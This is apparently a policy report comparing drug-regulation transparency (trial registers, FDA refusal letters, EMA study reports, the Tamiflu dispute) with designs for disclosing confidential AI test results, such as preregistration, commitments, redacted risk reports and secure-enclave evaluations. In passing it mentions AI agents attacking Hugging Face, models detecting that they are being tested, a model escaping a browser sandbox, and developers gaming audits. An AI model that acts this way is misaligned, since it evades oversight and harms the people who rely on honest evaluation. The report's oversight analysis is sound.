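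Registration may have reduced biased reporting by making it harder for researchers to switch outcomes. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large US-government-funded trials of heart treatments and prevention. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. However, ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit. Reporting bias also fell for newer antidepressants as registration spread, but the cause is similarly uncertain.

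A trial register lets readers notice when researchers switch outcomes, but it doesn't prevent switching. Goldacre's team checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and judged that 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction letter. The journals published fewer than half of the letters.

The clearest case of posted results changing prescribing is the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, though the results were posted because of a legal settlement, not the 2007 law. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, 2011) recounts how New York's attorney general accused GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 of hiding the harms of an antidepressant, and how the settlement required the company to post its trial results. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski then pooled 42 rosiglitazone trials, 27 of them unpublished, and reported in 2007 that the odds of a heart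 attack were 43% higher on the drug. The company had given the FDA and the EMA a similar analysis in 2006, but the agencies did not publish it because they treated the results as proprietary.

American doctors prescribed far less rosiglitazone after 2007, and the FDA restricted the drug in 2010. But it is unclear whether this saved lives, because even experts who had seen the full records of the company's main heart-safety trial disagreed about what they meant. An FDA reviewer who examined 549 patients' records found that some heart problems were missing, and the omissions favoured the drug four to one. Researchers at Duke University later re-examined the trial and found no clear extra risk, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions.

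### The FDA's published reviews

The FDA has published many of its reviewers' reports since the late 1990s, and a 2007 law required prompt publication for drugs with new active ingredients. Researchers used these reports to expose selective reporting of antidepressant trials. Americans' use of antidepressants kept rising afterwards, and it is hard to find an effect on prescribing. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the drugs still worked better than a placebo on average.

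Disclosure changed a recommendation more directly in Britain. According to Gøtzsche, the National Institute for Clinical Excellence found while drafting guidance on depression in children that the published trials favoured antidepressants, but the published and unpublished trials together did not. It had no legal right to the unpublished reports, but could use them because the British medicines regulator chose to make them public.

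Outsiders can sometimes see safety data before the FDA decides on a drug. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) lets the agency release a summary of the data on a pending drug for an advisory committee meeting. In 2005 one such committee backed muraglitazar, another diabetes drug. Outside researchers reanalysed the trial data released for the meeting and found about twice as many deaths, heart attacks and strokes on the drug as on the comparison treatments. Its developers dropped it the next year. But the FDA had asked for more heart-safety data a few days before the reanalysis appeared, so its own reviewers may have stopped the drug without outside help.

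The FDA doesn't publish review packages for drugs it never approves, and the packages it does publish don't include the company's own study reports. In 2018 it started a voluntary pilot to publish parts of those reports for up to nine newly approved drugs. Only Janssen took part, with one cancer drug, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020. AI developers would have similar reasons to stay out of a voluntary disclosure scheme.

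### Refusal letters

An FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters in 2010, and companies objected. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also decided against publishing them. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he said after leaving the agency that the obstacle had been the staff time needed to redact the letters, not the industry's objections.

In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all the letters concerned products that later won approval, and that most were already in the published review packages. The more important change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly.

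The FDA has kept that promise unevenly. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company, which wanted a larger role for companies and more careful redaction. The petition listed material that the FDA had failed to black out. The agency stopped publishing new letters that month but did not confirm the pause until July, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). Days later it released 16 more (BioCentury, *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’*, 2026). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of a new pause. But by 2 December the FDA had posted two letters sent to companies in November (Hobbs, *Watchdog Wednesday*, 2026). So the FDA still publishes letters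 about unapproved drugs, though outsiders can't be sure it publishes all of them.

The policy also conflicts with one of the FDA's own regulations, which forbids the agency to reveal before approval that an application exists, as Jungman (2025) notes in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency planned to propose a new rule in October 2026 to give its commissioner more discretion over the letters, but adds that agencies often miss such dates.

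The existence of a drug application is rarely secret in practice. RAPS's *Why doesn't FDA publicly disclose all NDAs and BLAs* describes a study that found companies had themselves disclosed 97.6% of applications in 2016, mostly within a week of submitting them. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), from the consumer group CSPI, suggests that FOIA should not prevent the FDA from releasing a document if the agency told the company at submission that it would not treat the document as confidential. The same approach could work for AI reviews if developers agreed to submit on those terms.

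Publication has made at least some companies more open. Disc Medicine published its own refusal letter in February 2026 when it announced the decision, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Hobbs advises companies to write their press releases on the assumption that investors will soon read the letter. Nobody has yet repeated the 2015 comparison of letters with press releases, which would show whether such openness is typical. It is also too early to tell whether the letters help other companies design better trials, one of the benefits that FDA's *Complete Response Letters* describes.

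### Study reports from Europe and Canada

Until 2010 researchers could not get unpublished study reports from the EMA. Gøtzsche and a colleague spent three years asking for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency objected that release would harm commercial interests and take too much work, and that the reports would be worthless after redaction. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, read the files and found no commercially confidential information in them. After the ombudsman publicly accused it of maladministration, the EMA adopted a policy of releasing reports on request. It then released more than 1.9 million pages in less than three years, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*.

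Some companies sued to stop these releases because they feared that rivals would use the reports to win approval abroad. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* describes this risk as theoretical. In 2013 AbbVie persuaded a judge to block the release of reports on its drug Humira while the case continued. The EU's highest court overturned the order that November, and AbbVie dropped the case in 2014 after the EMA accepted some redactions. PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health continued their own cases and lost on appeal in January 2020. The court refused to presume that a whole study report is confidential, so a company has to explain how releasing a particular passage would harm it.

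Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes clinical reports without being asked. The policy covers refused and withdrawn applications as well as approved drugs, and anyone with a free account can read the reports. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists their contents: the clinical overview, the clinical summary and the study reports, with the protocol, a blank patient form and the statistical methods. The reports omit the lists of individual patients' data, so a reader can check a company's plan against its results but can't redo the analysis from the patient data.

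In the first year, to October 2017, the EMA published 3,279 documents, totalling 1,308,244 pages, from 54 applications (Henry-Eude, in *EMA update on Clinical Data Publication (CDP)*). It counted 3,641 users and 80,537 downloads. The EMA accepted only 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and these affected about 130 pages (0.01%). This suggests that companies ask for more secrecy than they can justify, although the EMA wrote the openness policy and so was not a neutral judge of their requests.

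Publication that depends on spare staff is easy to cut when an agency is busy. The EMA suspended publication in December 2018 because Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and in 2020 it resumed only for COVID-19 products. According to *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024), publication for other new drugs restarted in September 2023, and the suspension left a backlog of more than 1,800 applications. The EMA proposed to publish the backlog only on request. It widened the policy again in 2025 and published 5,370 documents from 92 applications that year, according to its *Chapter 2*.

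Health Canada's policy rests on regulations that took effect in March 2019, so it is harder to suspend. Under these regulations, most clinical information stops being confidential once Health Canada approves or refuses a drug. Health Canada had earlier offered the researcher Peter Doshi trial reports only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He sued, and in 2018 a federal judge ruled the demand unreasonable. The two agencies have worked on aligning their procedures, which could save companies from redacting the same report twice (Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*).

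Download counts show demand for the reports but don't measure whether the reports have made medicine safer. In interviews for *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, researchers who had used study reports said their analyses would have been impossible without them, but they had obtained the reports before the policy began. Independent checks remain rare. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* cites a 2014 survey that found only 37 published reanalyses of randomised trials, five of them by entirely independent researchers. Thirteen of the 37 reached a different interpretation from the original article. Researchers presumably choose trials they already distrust, so the share would be lower for trials picked at random.

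One of the best-known later reanalyses was of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The original 2001 article called the drug effective and generally well tolerated. In 2015 a team led by Joanna Le Noury reanalysed the trial using the company's study reports and some patient records. They found no benefit over a placebo, and counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour on paroxetine and one on the placebo. The reanalysis corrected the scientific record, but the FDA had already acted in 2004, when it put a boxed warning on antidepressants about suicidal behaviour in young people.

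### The fight over Tamiflu

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is the most famous example of why study reports should be released. Governments stockpiled the drug for an influenza pandemic, partly because they expected it to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. By 2014 the British government had spent about £424 million on it. The main evidence for those benefits was a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials, eight of which had never appeared in full in a journal.

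Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on that article. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked how its reviewers could trust eight trials they hadn't seen. Tom Jefferson's Cochrane team asked the article's authors for the data, and the authors referred them to Roche. The company offered access if the researchers signed a confidentiality agreement and kept its existence secret, but they refused. That December they withdrew their earlier conclusion that the drug reduced complications, and Roche promised to release the full study reports.

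Roche provided only the opening parts of ten reports, so the team turned to the EMA in January 2011. Within four months they had 16 unredacted reports totalling 25,453 pages, according to *Open data 5 years on*. These were also incomplete, because the EMA didn't hold every section. The *BMJ* began publishing its correspondence with the company, and other researchers and journalists joined the campaign. In April 2013 Roche agreed to release the study reports for 74 trials, and the researchers had them by autumn, nearly four years after the original promise.

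The resulting Cochrane review, published in April 2014, drew on 20 oseltamivir trials. In adults with flu-like illness, the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It made no clear difference to hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but this effect disappeared in trials that used a detailed form to diagnose pneumonia. About one extra patient in 28 felt nauseous, and about one extra in 22 vomited. Among healthy people who took the drug to prevent flu, the risk of symptomatic influenza fell by about 3 percentage points, but headaches and psychiatric side effects were more common.

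Roche rejected the conclusions and called the methods unclear and inappropriate. Its supporters pointed to a study of 29,234 patients admitted to hospital during the 2009 pandemic, in which the odds of death were 19% lower for those given this class of drug. Roche helped fund that study, which was not a randomised trial. Patients who die soon after admission have less time to receive treatment, which can make a drug look more effective than it is, though the researchers tried to adjust for timing.

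In January 2015, Joanna Dobson, Richard Whitley, Stuart Pocock and Arnold Monto, also funded by Roche, published a more serious challenge. They had individual records for 4,328 adults in nine trials. Across all these patients, symptoms ended 17.8 hours sooner on the drug, almost the same as Cochrane's figure. But among those with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of patients on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on a placebo, and fewer patients on the drug needed antibiotics for chest complications.

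The two teams disagreed mainly about which patients to count. The drug can't help someone who doesn't have influenza, so including everyone with a cough and fever will dilute any benefit. Jefferson's team replied that doctors usually prescribe it before a test result is available, and that the drug may affect the antibody test used to confirm infection, which would mean the infected patients in the treatment and control groups were not comparable. In 2023 a Canadian team pooled 15 trials with 6,295 infected outpatients and found no significant reduction in hospital admissions (risk ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.27). This supports Cochrane's conclusion more than Roche's, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit.

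Policy changed less than the evidence did. The World Health Organization moved oseltamivir to a lower tier of its list of essential medicines in 2017, while American health officials kept recommending it. The doubts had never been completely secret. Gøtzsche notes that the drug's American label said that nobody had shown it to prevent complications, whereas the EMA's product summary said that it did prevent them. Governments could have read that label before they bought their stockpiles. The study reports added the detail that let outsiders work out which agency was right, or at least why the two disagreed.

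### Redaction at 500 pages a month

The FDA treats study reports as confidential, with few exceptions, so researchers who want a company's full file usually have to make a FOIA request. In August 2021 a group called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked for the data behind the licence for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and sued three weeks later. The FDA proposed to release 500 pages a month. It said staff had to check every line for personal and commercial information, and the branch handling the request had ten employees.

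The agency first estimated the file at 329,000 pages, which would have taken almost 55 years at 500 pages a month. It later counted at least 451,000 pages, which would have taken just over 75 years at the same rate.

On 6 January 2022 Judge Mark Pittman ordered the FDA to release 12,000 pages by the end of the month and then 55,000 every 30 days from 1 March. At that rate the FDA would release the remaining 439,000 pages in eight batches and finish in late September, less than nine months after the order. The judge later adjusted the monthly amounts to give the agency time to prepare. In December 2024 he also ordered the agency to release the file on the vaccine's emergency authorisation.

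The EMA had published 1.3 million pages in its first year under Policy 0070. At the FDA's proposed pace, that would have taken 218 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Pfizer request covered patient-level records that the EMA doesn't publish. But much of the difference arises because companies do the redaction in Europe. They have to submit a proposed public version within 30 days of the expert committee's opinion, and the EMA only checks it. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a similar proposal for the US, in which companies would have to justify each redaction and the FDA would make the final decision. Companies know which passages are sensitive, but they also have the most reason to remove too much.

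### What happened to innovation and candour

Despite companies' fears, nobody seems to have documented a case in which a competitor used a report published under Policy 0070 to win an approval it would otherwise have missed. The EMA reported full compliance in the policy's first year, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because few companies would give up the European market over a published report. If disclosure discouraged a small firm from starting a risky project, the lost drug would not appear in any agency's statistics.

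The effect on candour is even less certain. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who represents the industry's side, told a conference in June 2026 that publishing letters about unapproved drugs was unlawful and could hinder companies' discussions with the FDA (RAPS's *Expert*). Reviewers might also write more guardedly if they expect investors to read the letters. Both fears are plausible, but no published study has compared the letters or meetings before and after September 2025.

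Registration and posted results have improved what outsiders know about trials, and the rosiglitazone case shows that this can change prescribing. There is no comparable evidence that Policy 0070, Health Canada's release or the publication of refusal letters has improved prescribing or safety decisions. Even a large effect would be hard to measure, because companies may run and report their trials more carefully when they know outsiders will read the results.

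Experience with published drug data therefore gives good reason to doubt that publishing test results would ruin AI developers commercially. But drug companies have to submit their data, so their experience is weak evidence that AI developers would keep volunteering results once they knew the results would be published.

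## Ways to keep AI test data confidential and still answer to the public

A government could publish the plan for an AI test but keep the questions secret, or announce a verdict immediately and release the evidence six months later. Developers and outside testers have tried several such arrangements, mostly on a small scale and so far always on terms the developer accepted.

| Design | What stays secret | What the public gets | Who checks |
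|---|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | The questions, if necessary | The plan before the test and the results after it | Anyone who compares the two |
| Redacted decision memo | Passages that would help attackers or rivals | The decision and most of the reasons | An outside reviewer who reads the full text |
| Release after a fixed delay | Dangerous details, until a set date | A summary at once and the details later | Anyone, once the date arrives |
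| Full reports to auditors or cleared legislators | Nearly everything | At most, the readers' conclusions | The auditors or legislators |
| Aggregated annual report | Names and individual cases | Totals | Usually only the office that compiles them |
| Access for independent researchers | Whatever the contract protects | The researchers' findings, after redaction | The researchers |
| Tests on protected hardware | The model from the tester, and the questions from the developer | The score, if both sides agree | Both sides, through a record that the chip signs |

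### Registering a test before running it

The FDA could tell when a company had switched a trial's main outcome because it already had the trial plan. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a similar system for AI. Before testing a model, evaluators would write down what they want to measure and how they will analyse the results, and file this plan in a repository that records the date. Afterwards they would file a final report alongside the plan. They could depart from the plan as long as they explained why.

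Suppose a model breaks into a certain system on 15% of attempts, and a developer gives it 20 attempts. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.85^20, or about 4%. But if the developer repeats the whole test ten times, it has a 33% chance of getting at least one run with no successes, and it could publish only that run. With a register, readers would see ten plans and one report, or a plan for 200 attempts and results for 20.

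A developer could still run the test in private and register the plan only if it liked the result. Carro and colleagues suggest letting reviewers ask for changes to each plan, since a developer could not make those changes to a test it had already run. This safeguard matters more for AI than for drugs, because AI tests are much easier to hide.

Carro and colleagues illustrate their protocol with five existing studies and a hypothetical one, so it has not yet been tested in a government review. They advise against using it on very short timelines, which might rule out some 30-day reviews. They also leave open who would run the register. The EU's AI Office is an obvious candidate, and two of the ten authors work there, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

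If a plan has to stay secret so that developers can't train on the questions, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the plan and a long random number. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes this as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the plan and ρ is the random number. The string must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the plan from it, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly find a different plan that produces the same string. When the evaluator retires the test, it publishes m and ρ, and anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. A regulator could instead check the plan privately, an option that *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes.

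The random number matters most when the document is short. If a tester committed to a score between 0 and 100 without one, anyone could compute all 101 possible strings and see which one matched.

A developer can commit to a model in the same way. With a cryptographic proof for each answer, customers could then check that they are using the model that passed. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a procedure in which the developer sees the audit data before committing to a model, so it could train one specially for the audit. Committing first would prevent this, though the developer would need a new commitment, and arguably a new test, after every update.

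### What the final report should contain

A registered plan is of little use if the final report is too vague to compare with it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, drew up a list of reporting items from 52 papers on AI evaluation and tested it in interviews with 12 people who run or use evaluations. (The project is separate from Dhar and colleagues' similarly named EvalCards.)

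The list follows a test from start to finish. Evaluators first explain what they want to measure and why the test measures it. Before the run, they record the scoring rules, the pilot results, the baselines, and any sign that the model was exposed to the questions or detects that it is being tested. During the run, they log the settings and any changes they make. The remaining items cover who can get the data, who will maintain the test, and whether others can repeat it. An evaluator could publish nearly all of this without revealing any of the questions.

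Few evaluators publish all the settings needed to repeat their tests. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. These were public results, so secrecy can't explain most of the gaps.

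The software fills in each card from published material, so a card can't show a test that nobody reported. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to be recorded in separate registers.

### Risk reports with redactions

A reviewer could publish a decision memo stating its decision about a model, the standard it applied and the evidence it relied on, with only the sensitive passages blacked out. The FDA's review packages for approved drugs come close to this. No government is known to publish such a memo on a frontier model. The closest equivalent is a developer's own risk report with an outside review.

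Anthropic has published several of these reports, and METR has reviewed some of them. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. It read the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. It also saw an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a review published in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

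When METR later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that the public can't see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic also supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions rely on non-public evidence, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR (2026) published both the original and the updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

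Outside review of the unredacted report is better than a redacted report alone, because someone outside the company has seen the redacted material. But the company decides whether to invite a reviewer. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy promises a risk report every three to six months but requires outside review only in certain circumstances. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a report with a redacted incident that the company's own model, Claude, had judged important and publishable in some form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of these reports, but TNW found that it had not done so.

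### Publishing after a fixed delay

Security researchers have long kept software flaws secret for a limited time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual limit as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The deadline gives users time to update and maintainers a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

Anthropic combined this delay with commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published commitments to some of their reports on flaws and exploits. They promised to replace each commitment with the document itself within 135 days of notifying the affected party. They concede that the files could even be empty, because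 a commitment proves nothing about a file's contents. Until the documents come out, readers know only that Anthropic has some files and can't swap them for others.

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of its findings, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. An entry begins as a commitment and a date (Anthropic, 2026). The flaw's severity is added once Anthropic has told the maintainer, and the project and type of bug are added when the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the commitment stays on the page with a label. A register of AI tests would benefit from the same rule, because it would prevent developers from erasing the record of a test they had abandoned.

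The ledger's dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the commitment. An independent timestamp would fix this. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

A fixed delay can also run out before the danger has passed. By early November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629 (12%). A fixed delay hardly works for biology, since nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in 90 days.

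### Full reports for auditors and legislators

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine frontier developers much as accountants examine companies' books. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would read the full version. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would mean the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the model changes in ways that undermine them, which would suit AI better than a one-off approval.

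An auditor that depends on repeat business may go easy on its client. Proposed safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess models in the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. The aim is to stop the NSA from both setting the standards and assessing the models. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, a division of work similar to that in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a MITRE centre, which already have secure facilities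 and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The Federation accepts that another stage would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and sponsors one of the four, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An extra assessor could still catch technical errors. The public would learn more from another part of the proposal, under which NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for who can become a trusted partner.

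Legislators with access to classified reports can question officials and cut budgets, which auditors can't do. But these legislators may be unable to tell voters what they find. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act in a way that would anger Americans, but the law prevented them from explaining the interpretation. The public learned about the mass collection of phone records two years later, from Edward Snowden's leaks. For AI reviews, a committee could at least publicly confirm that it had received a report on every covered model and say whether it had objected to any release.

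### Annual totals

California will start publishing anonymised totals of AI safety incidents in 2027, so there are no reports to assess yet. Similar totals could be especially useful for confidential testing. Without naming companies, CAISI could publish how many of its evaluations found a serious flaw and how many of those led to a repair or a delay before release. Outsiders could then begin to judge whether its work changes decisions.

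Anonymity is difficult because there are few frontier developers. If three companies submitted models in a year and the published total showed one serious flaw, the two companies without the flaw could say so, which would expose the third. Officials might respond by merging categories until the totals contain very little information.

Totals also need clear definitions. Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 flaws they reviewed. But it sent 3,225 others straight to maintainers without that check, and warns that these may include false alarms. A reader who saw only the total of 5,087 reported flaws wouldn't know that outside firms hadn't checked most of them. Someone independent would need to check California's figures too, since the public can't see the filings behind them.

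### Researchers inside the company

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work inside the company to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The researchers had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved in the attack.

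OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. It also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR wrote there that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. A government reviewer could ask for the same right, which wouldn't harm a company whose redactions are innocent.

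METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR had asked for much broader access after such incidents, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

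Similar limits applied to the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, according to METR's explanation quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic first made testers of Mythos Preview sign confidentiality agreements that stopped them from sharing findings, then relaxed the restriction in May 2026.

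### Tests that neither side can see into

Outside testers usually have to trust a developer not to keep their questions, and developers rarely let outsiders hold their models' weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chips also sign a record of the software they are running. The developer checks this record before sending in the weights, and the tester checks it before sending in the questions. The enclave runs the test after both sides have approved the code, and releases only the results they agreed to share.

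They worked with the auditing nonprofit AVERI and the benchmark consortium MLCommons to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set on harmful content in a Singaporean context. A 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

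The Gemini trial still required a lot of trust in Google. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these weaknesses. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power. The trial used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many working together.

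The method probably suits fixed sets of questions better than searching for jailbreaks. AISI's testers got some of their best results by showing OpenAI their attacks and trying again after each repair, and a developer that never sees the test can't make those repairs. Protected hardware also doesn't oblige anyone to publish a bad score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that future devices could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, which would give reviewers at least part of the missing list of tests.

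### A dangerous exploit, line by line

Suppose a government tester gives an unreleased model 20 attempts to break out of a popular web browser. The model succeeds three times, using an unreported flaw. The tester immediately tells the browser's maker and the model's developer. In the table, "at once" means the day the developer releases the model or announces that it won't.

| Line in the test record | When to publish it | Why |
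|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model, for how long, and which safeguards were on | At once | Readers need it to interpret the result, and it doesn't help an attacker |
| The commitment to the test plan, with its original date, and any departures from the plan | At once | Readers can look for repeated tests or switched outcomes |
| Three escapes in 20 attempts, using an unknown flaw in an unnamed browser | At once | It shows what the model can do without showing how |
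| What the tester recommended and what the developer did | At once | It shows whether the review changed anything |
| A commitment to the full report on the flaw | At once | Nobody can quietly rewrite the report later |
| The browser's name and a description of the flaw | Later: about 45 days after a patch, or after 90 days without one | Users get time to update |
| How the tester got past the model's safeguards | Later, once developers have blocked the method | It may work on other models too |
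| The test's instructions and scoring code | Later, when the tester retires the test | Developers could train on them |
| Transcripts of the 20 attempts | Later, with redactions; auditors get them in full at once | They contain the exploit, but also the best evidence of what happened |
| The working exploit code | Never, as a rule | Many people install patches late, and a description is usually enough for defenders |
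| The model's weights and training methods | Never | Thieves and rivals could copy the model |

This division broadly follows the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which advises evaluators to explain what risk they are testing for and which uses of the model their results apply to. According to UK AISI's summary of the paper, evaluators can still withhold cyber and weapons datasets and details of jailbreaks.

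A developer would probably object most to publishing the tester's recommendations and what it did about them. This information would be of little use to an attacker, but it could embarrass the developer, and neither federal scheme requires anyone to release it.

The dates for the browser flaw would need an exception for software that takes years to replace, such as the controls in a power station. A tester could ask an outside body for an extension and, if it received one, announce the extension and the new date. If the test had instead found a workable route to a pathogen, the tester would never publish the method but could still publish the verdict and the developer's response at once.

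## How regulatory review shifts legal liability

In the United States, people injured by a drug normally sue its maker under state law, and FDA approval doesn't automatically protect the company. The company's strongest defence is federal preemption, which can end a case before a jury hears any evidence. Some states also have a compliance defence, a statute that limits or bars claims over a product that met the government's rules. A company with neither defence can still cite the review as evidence that it took reasonable care, though the jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. If the company got its product through review by deceiving the regulator, injured people may be unable to sue over the deception.

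### Four Supreme Court cases

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected a claim that a consultancy had misled the FDA. The FDA had twice refused to clear a set of bone screws for use in the spine. Their maker, advised by the consultancy, Buckman, applied again and described the screws as being for arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them, and surgeons legally used them in spines. Patients who blamed the screws for their injuries then sued Buckman. The Court reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and needs freedom to decide when to use them. It also feared that companies worried about state juries would flood the agency with documents it didn't want.

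The outcome of *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) depended on how thoroughly the FDA had reviewed the device. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst in one of his coronary arteries. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review for medical devices, which takes its staff an average of 1,200 hours. A 1976 law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Court held, eight to one, that a jury verdict against Medtronic would count as such a requirement. Medtronic had lost a similar argument in 1996 over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared because it resembled older products. That review took about 20 hours and assessed similarity more than safety. Patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's rules.

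Federal law has no such clause for prescription drugs. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not have given a stronger warning because the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because an FDA rule lets a company strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, and the record did not show that the agency had given the injection method more than passing attention.

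*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) explained what counts as clear evidence. More than 500 patients who had taken Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax sued the company over unusual thigh bone breaks. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures" in 2008, but the FDA rejected the wording because stress fractures might not be clearly related to the reported breaks. The Court ruled that a judge, not a jury, decides whether such a refusal preempts a claim. The company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then said it would not approve one. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found the FDA's rejection letter too ambiguous to meet that test.

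### What the regulator knew, and when

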